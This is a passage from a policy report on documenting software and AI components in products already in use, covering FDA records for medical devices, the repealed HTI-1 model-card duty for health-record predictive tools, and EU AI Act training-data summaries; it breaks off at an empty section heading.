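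Sales from before 2023 can still create liability in another way. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) describes growing enforcement risk under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money by deception. In July 2025 the genetic-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle Justice Department allegations under the Act. The department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies systems with security weaknesses and misrepresented the software's compliance with security standards. The case did not depend on a retroactive duty because the allegations concerned what Illumina told buyers at the time. The settlement made no finding of liability, and the Act does not help owners whose suppliers made no false statements.

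### Equipment that outlasts its software

Medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, according to a notice the FBI sent to the health industry in September 2022. Its software usually has a much shorter life. The FBI reported that 53% of connected hospital devices had known critical vulnerabilities, and that more than 40% of devices at the end of their life offered few or no security patches.

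A hospital can lose support for many machines at once, as happened with imaging equipment. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in 2020 that 83% of the medical imaging devices it observed ran unsupported operating systems. The main cause was that Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 7 in January of that year, although the scanners themselves worked as they had before. Figures like these often come from companies that sell device-monitoring products and see only their customers' networks, so they are better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

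The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published principles for legacy devices in 2023. It defines a legacy device as one that cannot reasonably be protected against current threats, whatever its age, so a three-year-old device on an abandoned operating system qualifies. The Forum divides a device's life into development, full support, limited support and end of support. It recommends that manufacturers tell customers well in advance when each stage will end and share component information while they still support the device.

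The Forum expects responsibility for security to pass to the hospital when support ends. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, recommended ways to manage this in a 2023 report that FDA commissioned. They included a pilot to collect data on legacy devices, drafting standard agreements for sharing information, and mutual aid between hospitals. MITRE also recommended research into modular design, so that a hospital might one day replace an ageing computer without replacing the scanner around it.

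FDA's separate 2016 guidance on managing security after sale recommends that manufacturers keep watching for vulnerabilities in devices on the market. When a manufacturer can't fix one quickly, the guidance says it should tell customers about other protections, such as disconnecting the device from a network. These are recommendations as well, and they depend on the manufacturer still existing and having engineers who know the product.

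Once the manufacturer has stopped support, the hospital bears nearly all the cost, either of network changes, monitoring and staff time or of replacing the machine years before it wears out. Manufacturers can argue that the hospital knew the support date and chose to continue. Hospitals can answer that the manufacturer selected an operating system with a ten-year life for a machine with a twenty-year life, and often didn't mention the mismatch at the sale. The hospitals' argument seems stronger for devices bought before regulators began asking for support dates, because buyers then had little chance to account for the mismatch in the price. The MITRE and Forum proposals provide no money to correct the mismatch. A small hospital with thin margins is likely to keep the machine connected and accept the risk.

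### What public records reveal about AI devices

FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on it in October 2026, the earliest from 1995. Each entry records one authorisation, so successive versions of a product can appear separately. An entry lists only the decision date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code. A hospital can use the list to learn that a device contains AI, but has to look for information about the model or its data in the public summary that FDA releases with most authorisations.

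These summaries often omit basic information about the AI model. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored the summaries of 1,012 devices that FDA had reviewed up to December 2024. A summary could earn up to 17 points, one for each characteristic it reported, such as the data source, the dataset size, whether there was a clinical study and how accurate the model was. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, over half reported no performance figure, and more than nine in ten did not identify the source of the training data.

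In 2021 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published voluntary principles of good machine learning practice, which encourage transparency. Devices reviewed afterwards scored 0.88 points higher on average, a modest effect. Even if every later device had gained that much, each would still have missed most of the available points.

The score weights every item equally, so omitting a minor detail from the summary lowers it as much as omitting the training data. It also measures only what the public can read. FDA reviewers may have seen far more, and a device with a score of 2 could have excellent evidence behind it. But a hospital deciding what to do with an old device may have only the public summary.

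Other studies with different samples and questions found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 53% of the summaries for 691 devices omitted the training sample size. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, recently enough that their makers could have known about the transparency principles. Only 15.5% of the summaries for these devices reported patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which a test correctly identifies sick and healthy people.

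A likely reason for the omissions is that a manufacturer filing a 510(k) must show that its device resembles an older one, and unusual technical details can invite questions. Lack of space does not explain them, since the 1,227 decision documents collected for *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* averaged 11 pages, and one ran to 77. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy that prepares such applications, describes in *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* how manufacturers often present new architectures in familiar terms to smooth the process. As a result, anyone trying to count the cleared devices that use foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) has to compare FDA's records with published papers and other sources. An imaging model from 2019 may well have started from a public network trained on everyday photographs, but its summary probably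 won't mention it.

Once devices are in use, FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined its reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, vague or misleading, and the reports had nothing on the size, origin or representativeness of the training data. A hospital therefore can't use MAUDE to check whether several failures had a common cause in the training data. Published trials rarely supply the missing information. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues could link only 2.5% of 1,357 cleared AI devices to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*.

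### What FDA asks makers of AI devices to disclose

FDA published a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 that would produce much better records. FDA says it wants to know about data because the model in an AI-enabled device is "part of the mechanism of action". It wants some of the information in the labelling, which includes the manuals and other material that users receive, and more of it in the confidential parts of the application. The table compares what would go in each for the topics closest to an AI component list.

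| Topic | For users, in the labelling | For FDA, in the application |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Sources and study sites | Names of the sites, dates of collection and limitations |
| Patients in the data | Sample size and demographic distributions | How well the data represent the intended patients |
| Correct answers used in training | Criteria or expertise behind them | Annotators' expertise, instructions and checks on quality |
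| Cleaning of the data | No separate item | Processing steps and treatment of missing data |
| Synthetic data | No separate item | How they were made and why they are suitable |
| Model design | High-level description | Detailed description, including any pretrained model |
| Known limitations | All known limitations | Limitations of each dataset |

Innolitics's list of the draft's contents includes an entry on pretrained models. That entry would bring base models into the application, but the labelling has no separate item for them, so a hospital might never learn which base model its device uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) adds that the draft does not directly address how manufacturers should integrate third-party or open-source foundation models, or the practical limits on tracing where data came from.

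The draft has not yet taken effect. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FDA put it among the documents it most wants to finalise over the following 12 months. The final version will still be a set of recommendations for new applications, so nobody will have to rewrite the labelling of a device that FDA cleared in 2019 and that hasn't changed since.

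FDA has only begun to ask questions about generative AI in medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force, and the agency leaves open on the paper's web page whether its current powers would cover the ideas. One idea addresses suppliers' secrecy by letting the developer of a foundation model voluntarily send FDA a confidential master file. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

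Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for subgroups of patients and commitments about updates. With such a file, FDA could find every device built on a faulty model without forcing the developer to publish anything. Hospitals would not see the files, so they would have to rely on FDA to run that search and warn them. FDA would still judge the finished device, and its manufacturer would remain responsible for it.

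MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. If FDA or Congress required base-model disclosure before the first such devices went on sale, there would be no older generative devices to exempt. It is too late to do this for the hundreds of predictive devices cleared before 2023, and a master file for them would depend on developers volunteering records of models they may have abandoned.

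### What a hospital can do with a list it cannot patch from

If Congress required manufacturers to document those older devices too, a sceptic could say that this would change nothing for a device whose manufacturer has stopped issuing patches. The hospital would learn that its scanner contains a faulty library, but the library would remain, and the manufacturer would have spent money that could have gone into a safer product.

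Hospitals can protect a device without repairing it. In January 2025 CISA and FDA warned that the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor, contained a backdoor and sent patient data to an outside address. No patch existed, so FDA told hospitals to unplug the network cable, switch off wireless and use the monitor only at the bedside, or to stop using it if staff relied on remote monitoring. The agencies also named a monitor sold by another company, Epsimed, because it was the same device relabeled. Otherwise, a hospital that knew its monitors only by brand name might not have realized it was affected. A component list would probably not have revealed the flaw, which CISA found by examining the software, but a record of who actually made each device would have shown which hospitals had to act.

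URGENT/11, a set of 11 flaws that researchers disclosed in 2019, was closer to the kind of case component lists are meant for. The flaws were in IPnet, networking software that some manufacturers kept using under licence after its original vendor stopped supporting it. FDA warned hospitals and patients in October 2019, while manufacturers were still working out which devices were affected. Those already identified included an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine. Hospitals with component lists could have started moving the affected machines to a protected part of the network on the first day.

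As in a manufacturer's own search, partly complete lists still save time if their gaps are marked. In a hypothetical hospital, 120 of 600 unsupported devices contain a newly discovered flaw, and moving one device to a separate network takes three hours. Without lists, careful staff would move all 600 devices, which takes 1,800 hours. With complete lists, they would move only the 120 flawed ones, which takes 360 hours. If half the devices have complete lists, the rest have lists marked as incomplete, and the flaw is spread evenly, staff would move 60 known cases and all 300 uncertain ones. That takes 1,080 hours, 720 fewer than without lists.

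A stronger sceptical argument is that the hospital should have isolated all 600 devices long ago, because old software will always turn out to have flaws. If it has done so, component lists save it much less. This is a good reason to spend on networks first, and to expect less from a retroactive duty in hospitals that already manage their equipment well. But isolation isn't always possible. A monitor that feeds a nurses' station has to send data, and a pump may need to receive drug limits from a server. For such devices the hospital has to choose between closer monitoring and replacement, and with a limited budget it needs to know which ones contain the worst components.

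Network protection doesn't stop a model from misreading certain patients' scans, so AI components need a different remedy. In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a program, cleared in 2020, that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung. Its maker has gone out of business, and nobody can retrain it. If the records show that the program was trained only on X-rays of adults, the hospital can stop using it for children. If the records don't mention age, the hospital can require a radiologist to check every child's scan regardless of the program's result, or can test the program on old X-rays with known diagnoses.

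Training records still matter when a hospital tests the program itself, because the result is trustworthy only if the program didn't learn from the same X-rays. FDA asks manufacturers to keep training and test data separate for this reason. A hospital that once supplied images to a developer may have no record of which product they went into. If the source of the training data is unknown, the hospital should test on X-rays taken after the program was cleared, which the developer can't have used for the cleared version.

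Many AI devices are also much easier to replace than the machines around them. The chest X-ray program runs on a server, and a hospital can switch it off in a day and return to its previous way of working. An AI function inside a scanner may be harder to separate, but staff can sometimes ignore or disable it and keep taking images. The case for documenting an abandoned model is therefore stronger than the sceptic's example of the scanner suggests, provided the record describes the patients whose data trained the model and identifies its base model. The SBOM required by section 524B does not include either.

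## The disclosure rule for predictive tools in health records

Many of the predictive tools that American hospitals use fall outside FDA's device review because they are features of the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. From 1 January 2025, a separate federal rule required vendors of certified record systems to disclose what data had trained these tools and how well they performed, even if hospitals had used them for years. The rule is the closest test so far of mandatory disclosure for AI already built into working products. The government has since repealed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

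### How the rule reached software already in use

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services like FDA, launched a certification programme for health record systems in 2010. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so uncertified systems are hard to sell. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified system, according to the latest survey cited by ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office called itself for a time.

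ONC added the AI duty through HTI-1, the first rule in a series on "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". The rule replaced an older criterion for software that helps staff make decisions (ONC, 2024). That criterion, in place since 2012, called for vendors to show the source or citation behind an alert. A citation is enough for a warning that two drugs interact, because a pharmacist can look up the study, but it helps little with a model whose rules are derived from patients' records.

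HTI-1 called such a model a predictive decision support intervention. The law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology based on "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A typical example is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The software reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, calculates a risk score, and warns staff when the score passes a threshold.

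Vendors that wanted to keep their certification for a basic record system had until the end of 2024, a little under a year after the rule was published, to meet the new criterion. The old one expired on 1 January 2025. The new criterion applied to the predictive tools that a vendor supplied in its certified product, regardless of when it had developed them, so a sepsis model from 2017 needed the same documentation as a new one.

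ONC attached the disclosure duty to continuing certification, so no vendor faced a penalty for having sold an undocumented tool in 2017. A vendor that could not document an old tool could remove it because, as Mintz points out, certified products did not have to include predictive tools. A hospital using the tool would then have lost it without learning anything about it.

This approach suits record systems because vendors continuously support and update them, and can add a screen of information to a system that a hospital installed ten years ago. The maker of an old factory camera usually has no such connection to its customers, and it has no certificate to lose.

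### What vendors had to disclose

Vendors had to provide 31 items, called source attributes, for each tool. Together they form what ONC and others call a model card, a short standard description of a model. The regulation sorts the attributes into nine groups. The examples in the table are for an imaginary sepsis alert.

| Group | Attributes | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer, who paid for development, and what the score means |
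| Purpose | 4 | For adults on general wards, to prompt a nurse to examine the patient |
| Cautions | 2 | Unsuitable for children or for patients just out of surgery |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients' records trained the model, and whether age or race is an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer looked for bias and tried to reduce it |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the model on another hospital's patients, and how |
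| Measures of performance | 5 | Accuracy on the developer's data and on outside data |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often somebody checks accuracy, and results at the hospital itself |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer revises the model or corrects its performance |

A card of this kind covers patients, intended use and accuracy much more fully than an AI component list does, but none of the 31 attributes identifies a base model or a software library. A hospital that read about a fault in a popular base model could not have used the cards to find out which of its tools contained that model.

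The cards did address a problem that hospitals had had with earlier tools. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on patients at one academic medical centre (cited in California Department of Justice, 2026). The model missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and it was much less accurate than the vendor had reported. A buyer who could see that nobody outside the company had tested a model would have had a reason to test it before relying on it.

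The rule allowed for missing evidence, which is most likely with old models. The software had to indicate when information was not available on external validation, results in local data, update schedules and some other items. This let a vendor certify an old tool honestly without commissioning new studies. The rule made no such allowance for the description of the training data, so a vendor whose engineers had not recorded which patients they included would have had to reconstruct that record or withdraw the tool.

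Vendors also had to manage the risks of each tool they supplied, a duty the law firm Hooper Lundy divides into risk analysis, risk mitigation and governance. They had to review their risk practices and the attributes regularly and publish information about how they managed risk, as the health technology association HIMSS notes in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

### Tools that came from somebody else

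Record systems often run tools that the record vendor did not make. HIMSS lists health systems, third-party developers and publishers of medical education among the sources. How HTI-1 treated such a tool depended on who supplied it to the hospital. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), the duty applied to tools "supplied as part of certified health IT". If a record vendor bought a sepsis model from a start-up and included it in its product, the vendor had to provide the card, so it had to get the answers from the start-up.

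If the hospital bought the same model directly from the start-up and connected it to the record, no federal certification rule required anyone to fill in the card. The record system only had to provide the fields and let selected users at the hospital complete them. The hospital could ask the start-up for the information, but the start-up had no duty to reply. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out that the disclosure duty covered only certified products, so it also left out most other software.

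ONC had proposed a stronger rule that would have required record systems to tell users when attributes for a third party's tool were missing, but it dropped this requirement from the final version. Record vendors cannot make an outside developer reveal anything, and they may not know that a program connected to their system contains a predictive model. These difficulties were probably a major reason for ONC's decision, because it is hard to certify compliance with a duty that depends on someone else's cooperation.

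Showing that a card is missing is much easier than filling one in, though. If a hospital has registered a tool as predictive, the software can detect empty fields without the developer's help. Without a notice, two alerts can appear on the same screen, one with 31 documented attributes and the other with none, and a doctor may assume that both met the same standard. ONC could have limited the notice to registered tools and removed most of the difficulty for vendors.

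*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance handbook, treats a hospital as a developer that must provide the 31 attributes itself if it builds a readmission model and deploys it in a certified health record. That reading seems too broad, because the duty fell on developers of certified software for the tools they supplied. Providing the attributes may still be good practice, since a hospital's own models are as likely as a vendor's to stay in use after the people who built them have left.

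### Who opened the cards

When ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, it wrote that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also said no published research had found that the attributes improved how healthcare organisations evaluated and used AI.

ONC's first statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public cannot see who opens the cards inside vendors' software. Public evidence would be missing whether hospital staff used the cards every day or never. ONC could have found out by asking vendors for access records. The second statement is stronger evidence, but the duty was less than a year old when ONC wrote it, and most researchers need longer than that to design a study, collect data and publish.

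The same lack of access makes it hard to judge what vendors wrote. Researchers could score more than a thousand FDA summaries because anyone can download them. HTI-1 required vendors to publish information about risk management, but they only had to make the cards themselves available to users of the software, so there is little independent evidence of how complete or accurate the cards were. Certification does not provide that evidence, because a card, like a component list, can be properly formed and still be wrong.

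In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent ONC a letter opposing the repeal, which included some evidence on the demand for information. His office had begun an inquiry in August 2022 into hospitals' use of commercial decision tools. Many hospitals replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said that important information was often hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

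The inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to provide the cards, so the replies are better evidence of the need for cards than of their effect. The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents belonged to a group devoted to the responsible use of AI, and their answers committed them to nothing. The Coalition's use of its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, is more useful evidence, because it suggests that some large buyers wanted cards enough to assign staff to work on them. Bonta gives no example of a hospital that rejected or changed a tool because of a card that HTI-1 required.

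*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* makes the source attributes a required item on the checklist for bringing a clinical AI tool into a hospital, and reports that several major academic centres adopted the model card format for their governance programmes. A checklist item does not prove that anybody read the answers closely, but it gives the card to a committee before the tool goes live, a use that a count of clicks by doctors and nurses would miss.

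### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, the Federal Register published HTI-5, a rule in which ONC proposed to remove the cards. It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one for decision support. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and was much narrower (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification*). It removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39.

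ONC abandoned 20 of its 34 proposed removals but still repealed the model card and risk management requirements, although a large majority of the comments on the cards opposed the repeal. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from three instructions that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the same December date for the repeal of the cards. Until then, the HTI-1 duty formally remains in force.

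ONC gave three main reasons in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. In the proposal, ONC had also objected that other companies selling similar AI did not have to provide cards. Bonta answered each of the proposal's reasons.

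ONC had argued that most clinicians "lack the time or technical background" to engage with the attributes. Bonta replied that this was a reason to improve the cards rather than abolish them. His office had spoken to providers who wanted understandable information from vendors. ONC is probably right about a nurse in the middle of a shift, but its observation contradicts what the department expected when it issued HTI-1. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported at the time that the department wanted clinical users to assess algorithms for fairness, validity and safety.

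Clinicians were never the only intended readers, however. Hooper Lundy describes the attributes as useful both for decisions about individual patients and for procurement. Nonalgorithmic reports that some HTI-5 commenters argued that the real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams choose tools, set thresholds and investigate complaints, and may need a card only a few times in a tool's life.

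A committee can make better use of a card than a nurse can, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the card for a sepsis alert states that, in tests at a large hospital where 10% of monitored patients had sepsis, the tool caught 80% of patients with sepsis and correctly ignored 90% of the others. Among 1,000 such patients, the alert would find 80 of the 100 with sepsis and raise 90 false alarms, so 47% of its alerts would be correct. A small hospital where only 2% of monitored patients have sepsis would get 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 14% would be correct.

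The committee at the small hospital can do this arithmetic once, then raise the threshold, restrict the tool to sicker wards or decline to buy it. A nurse responding to an alert can't make those decisions, so needs only the result. The calculation requires the card's performance figures and a description of the patients they were measured on, and a vendor's sales material may include neither.

The argument from other regulators is weaker. FDA does not review many of the tools inside health records. The remaining federal safeguard for those tools is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in healthcare. Its rules require providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a decision tool uses inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The vendor knows the inputs, and a model card listed the relevant ones. As Bonta warned,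 hospitals will still have to identify these inputs after the repeal, but no certification rule will require vendors to disclose them.

Vendors of certified records fairly complained that they had to document a bundled sepsis alert while a competitor could sell a similar one directly to the hospital without a card. But this unequal treatment is at least as good a reason to extend the duty to competitors as to repeal it. ONC may have lacked the power to extend it, since it sets conditions only for products that vendors submit for certification. Bonta answered that certification influences the whole industry because nearly all hospitals use certified products.

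The EHR Association (2026), the vendors' trade group, welcomed the final rule without mentioning the cards. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and dropped some proposals it had criticised.

### What the saving includes

The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This figure covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria unrelated to AI, and sums savings over an unlimited future. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the annual saving as $108.1 million from 2027, discounted at 7% in perpetuity. Dividing the annual figure by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, which roughly matches the total. Neither figure isolates the cost of the model cards, so the $1.55 billion cannot be used to estimate what AI disclosure cost vendors.

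The estimated savings also go to the companies that make the software. Hospitals that still want the information will have to get it another way, and Bonta objected that the proposal had not considered this burden. In a hypothetical example, a vendor spends 60 hours on a card for a tool that 300 hospitals use. If disclosure isn't required, 100 of those hospitals each send their own questionnaire, which takes the hospital six hours to write and review and the vendor four hours to answer. The questionnaires take 1,000 hours in total, more than 16 times as long as the card, and the other 200 hospitals still don't have the information.

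A sensible vendor would soon write one standard answer and send it to every hospital, which would recreate the model card and lose most of the saving. The repeal saves the most when few hospitals ask, but that is also when the fewest hospitals know what is in their predictive tools.

### What hospitals can still get

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their contracts and require new answers whenever a model is updated. A large hospital group negotiating a new purchase can probably get these terms, but a small hospital is in the same weak bargaining position as the small federal agencies that asked for component lists.

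For tools already in use, the cards that vendors wrote for 2025 and 2026 are worth saving. The repeal allows vendors to stop displaying and updating the attributes, but a hospital that copies them before that happens will have a record of what the vendor knew about each tool at the time. If a tool's accuracy later drops, staff can compare the patients it was trained on with those they treat now. The copy becomes less reliable each time the vendor changes the model, so the hospital should record the version number with it. A vendor that refuses to renew the whole card may still agree to report which entries have changed, since that is far less work.

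Some information can only come from the hospital's own records. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether treatments qualify for payment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI did not. A description of the training data would not have revealed this, and the public learned it only because the agency had kept records and a campaign group sued for them.

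A hospital can collect equivalent information about a sepsis alert by recording which alerts staff dismissed and which patients turned out to have sepsis, including those the tool missed. This works for tools of any age, even when the vendor has closed or the training records are lost. But a reliable answer requires enough patients, and a small hospital might need a year or more to notice that a tool performs badly for one group. If a card had shown that the training data included few such patients, the hospital could have started checking the tool's performance for that group on the first day.

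## European training-data summaries for models already on the market

Under HTI-1, a health-record vendor had to get answers from whoever had made the model inside its product. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, instead places the disclosure duty on the company that trained the model. Developers of large general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, even for models that were on the European market before the duty began. The deadline for these older models is 2 August 2027, so most of the evidence so far comes from newer ones.

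### Who owes what, and by when

The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the EU's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The press camera's base model, which only recognises objects, would almost certainly not qualify. A packaging machine sold in 2024 with a built-in assistant that tells operators how to clear a jam may well contain a general-purpose model.

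Article 53(1)(d) requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Article 53 also requires providers to give documentation to companies that build on the model, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, and the type and provenance of its training data. Providers don't have to make the documentation public, and they may protect trade secrets in it.

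Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the duty to publish a summary of their training data. A manufacturer that wants to run a model inside a machine usually needs one whose weights it can download, and many of those have open-source licences. For a machine that runs an open-source model, the public summary may be the only description of the training data that the Act guarantees.

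Article 111(3) gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. This deadline covers all of a provider's obligations, including documentation for companies that build on the model. OpenAI released its downloadable GPT-OSS models on 5 August 2025, so they do not get the extra two years. The article has no provision that ends the extension when a model is modified, so a provider might argue that an updated version of a 2024 model keeps the 2027 deadline.

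The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the template asks for

Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must give much more detail about some kinds of data than others.

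| Part of the form | What the provider enters | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model names and versions, any model it modified, release date, types of data, languages, latest collection date | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset | Names of smaller datasets |
| Private datasets | Whether rightsholders licensed data to it, and a general description of other private data | Licensors' names, and datasets that are not publicly known |
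| Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of website, the top internet domains | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and which of its products supplied them | Customers' data for fine-tuning a model for a specific purpose |
| Synthetic data | Models that generated the data | Quantities |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data that people labelled for the provider | Details of individual datasets |
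| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

The provider reports the size of its training data by choosing one of three ranges. For text, the highest is more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A public dataset counts as large, and must be named, if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that used 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every dataset above 150 billion tokens, but could describe one of 100 billion tokens, or roughly 75 billion words, in general terms.

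For crawled data, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A provider that crawled two million domains would list 200,000, and a small newspaper's site might not be among them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether providers should count the 10% separately for each type of data or across all of them.

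### Models built from other models

A company that modifies somebody else's model heavily enough can become the provider of the modified model. Its summary then has to cover only the data it used for the modification. The form's "model dependencies" field must name the earlier model and link to that model's summary, if one exists. The second company therefore doesn't have to describe data it never saw, and readers can follow the links back to the base model.

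Training-data summaries may be missing for both an adapted model and the base model it was built from. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so a subcontractor that adapts a language model for a packaging machine usually doesn't have to publish a summary. The base model may also be old enough that its summary isn't due until 2027.

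Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found that the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 did not describe the earlier model it was built from. They assumed that the earlier model was too old to need a summary yet, but were unsure how the law treats such cases, and took no points off. They want the summary form to state whether the base model has a summary and, if it doesn't, why.

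### What would justify a gap

The European Commission allows gaps in training-data summaries only for models released before 2 August 2025. The provider must have made its "best efforts" to find the information, and must show either that it is not available or that retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must also clearly state and justify the gap in the summary. This goes further than the rule for software component lists from CISA and its partners, which only requires authors to mark missing entries as unknown or withheld.

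Secrecy is not one of the two grounds for leaving gaps in a summary. The Commission took trade secrets into account when it decided what the form would require, so the gap clause does not allow a provider to withhold its top domains on the ground that they are confidential.

The notice gives no examples of a justified gap and does not define a disproportionate burden. The list of domains is a useful test because it is probably the most laborious entry. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which one computer reading a gigabyte per second would get through in about 11 hours. If the provider kept the address of each page with its text, counting the domains is a small job and not a disproportionate burden. If it discarded the addresses when it cleaned the text, it would have a much better case for a gap, because matching passages against public archives of the web would take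 far more work and might recover only some of the addresses.

Whether a provider can rely on the other ground, that information is unavailable, depends on why the records are gone. A provider that bought data in 2021 from a broker that has since closed can explain what it asked for and what is left, but one that deleted its crawling logs in autumn 2025, after the form was published, can hardly claim to have made its best efforts. A justification should therefore say when the records were lost and where the provider looked for them, though the notice requires neither.

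Outsiders can judge whether an explanation is plausible but, unlike the AI Office, cannot look in the provider's archives. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, lists the Office's powers to demand documents and information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The Office also opened three reporting channels: a complaint tool for the public, another for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A whistleblower such as a former data engineer may be the only person who can report that records described as unavailable are on a backup drive.

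The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission rules out checks on whether specific works were in the training data. The Office also has other priorities. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. These covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn concerned safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare.

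The AI Office will have years to find a false explanation of gaps in an older model's training-data summary. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would set a five-year limit on fines. Six kinds of investigative step could each restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. If the period began when a provider published a false explanation in August 2027, it would end in August 2032 or, with restarts, no later than August 2037.

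### What providers have published

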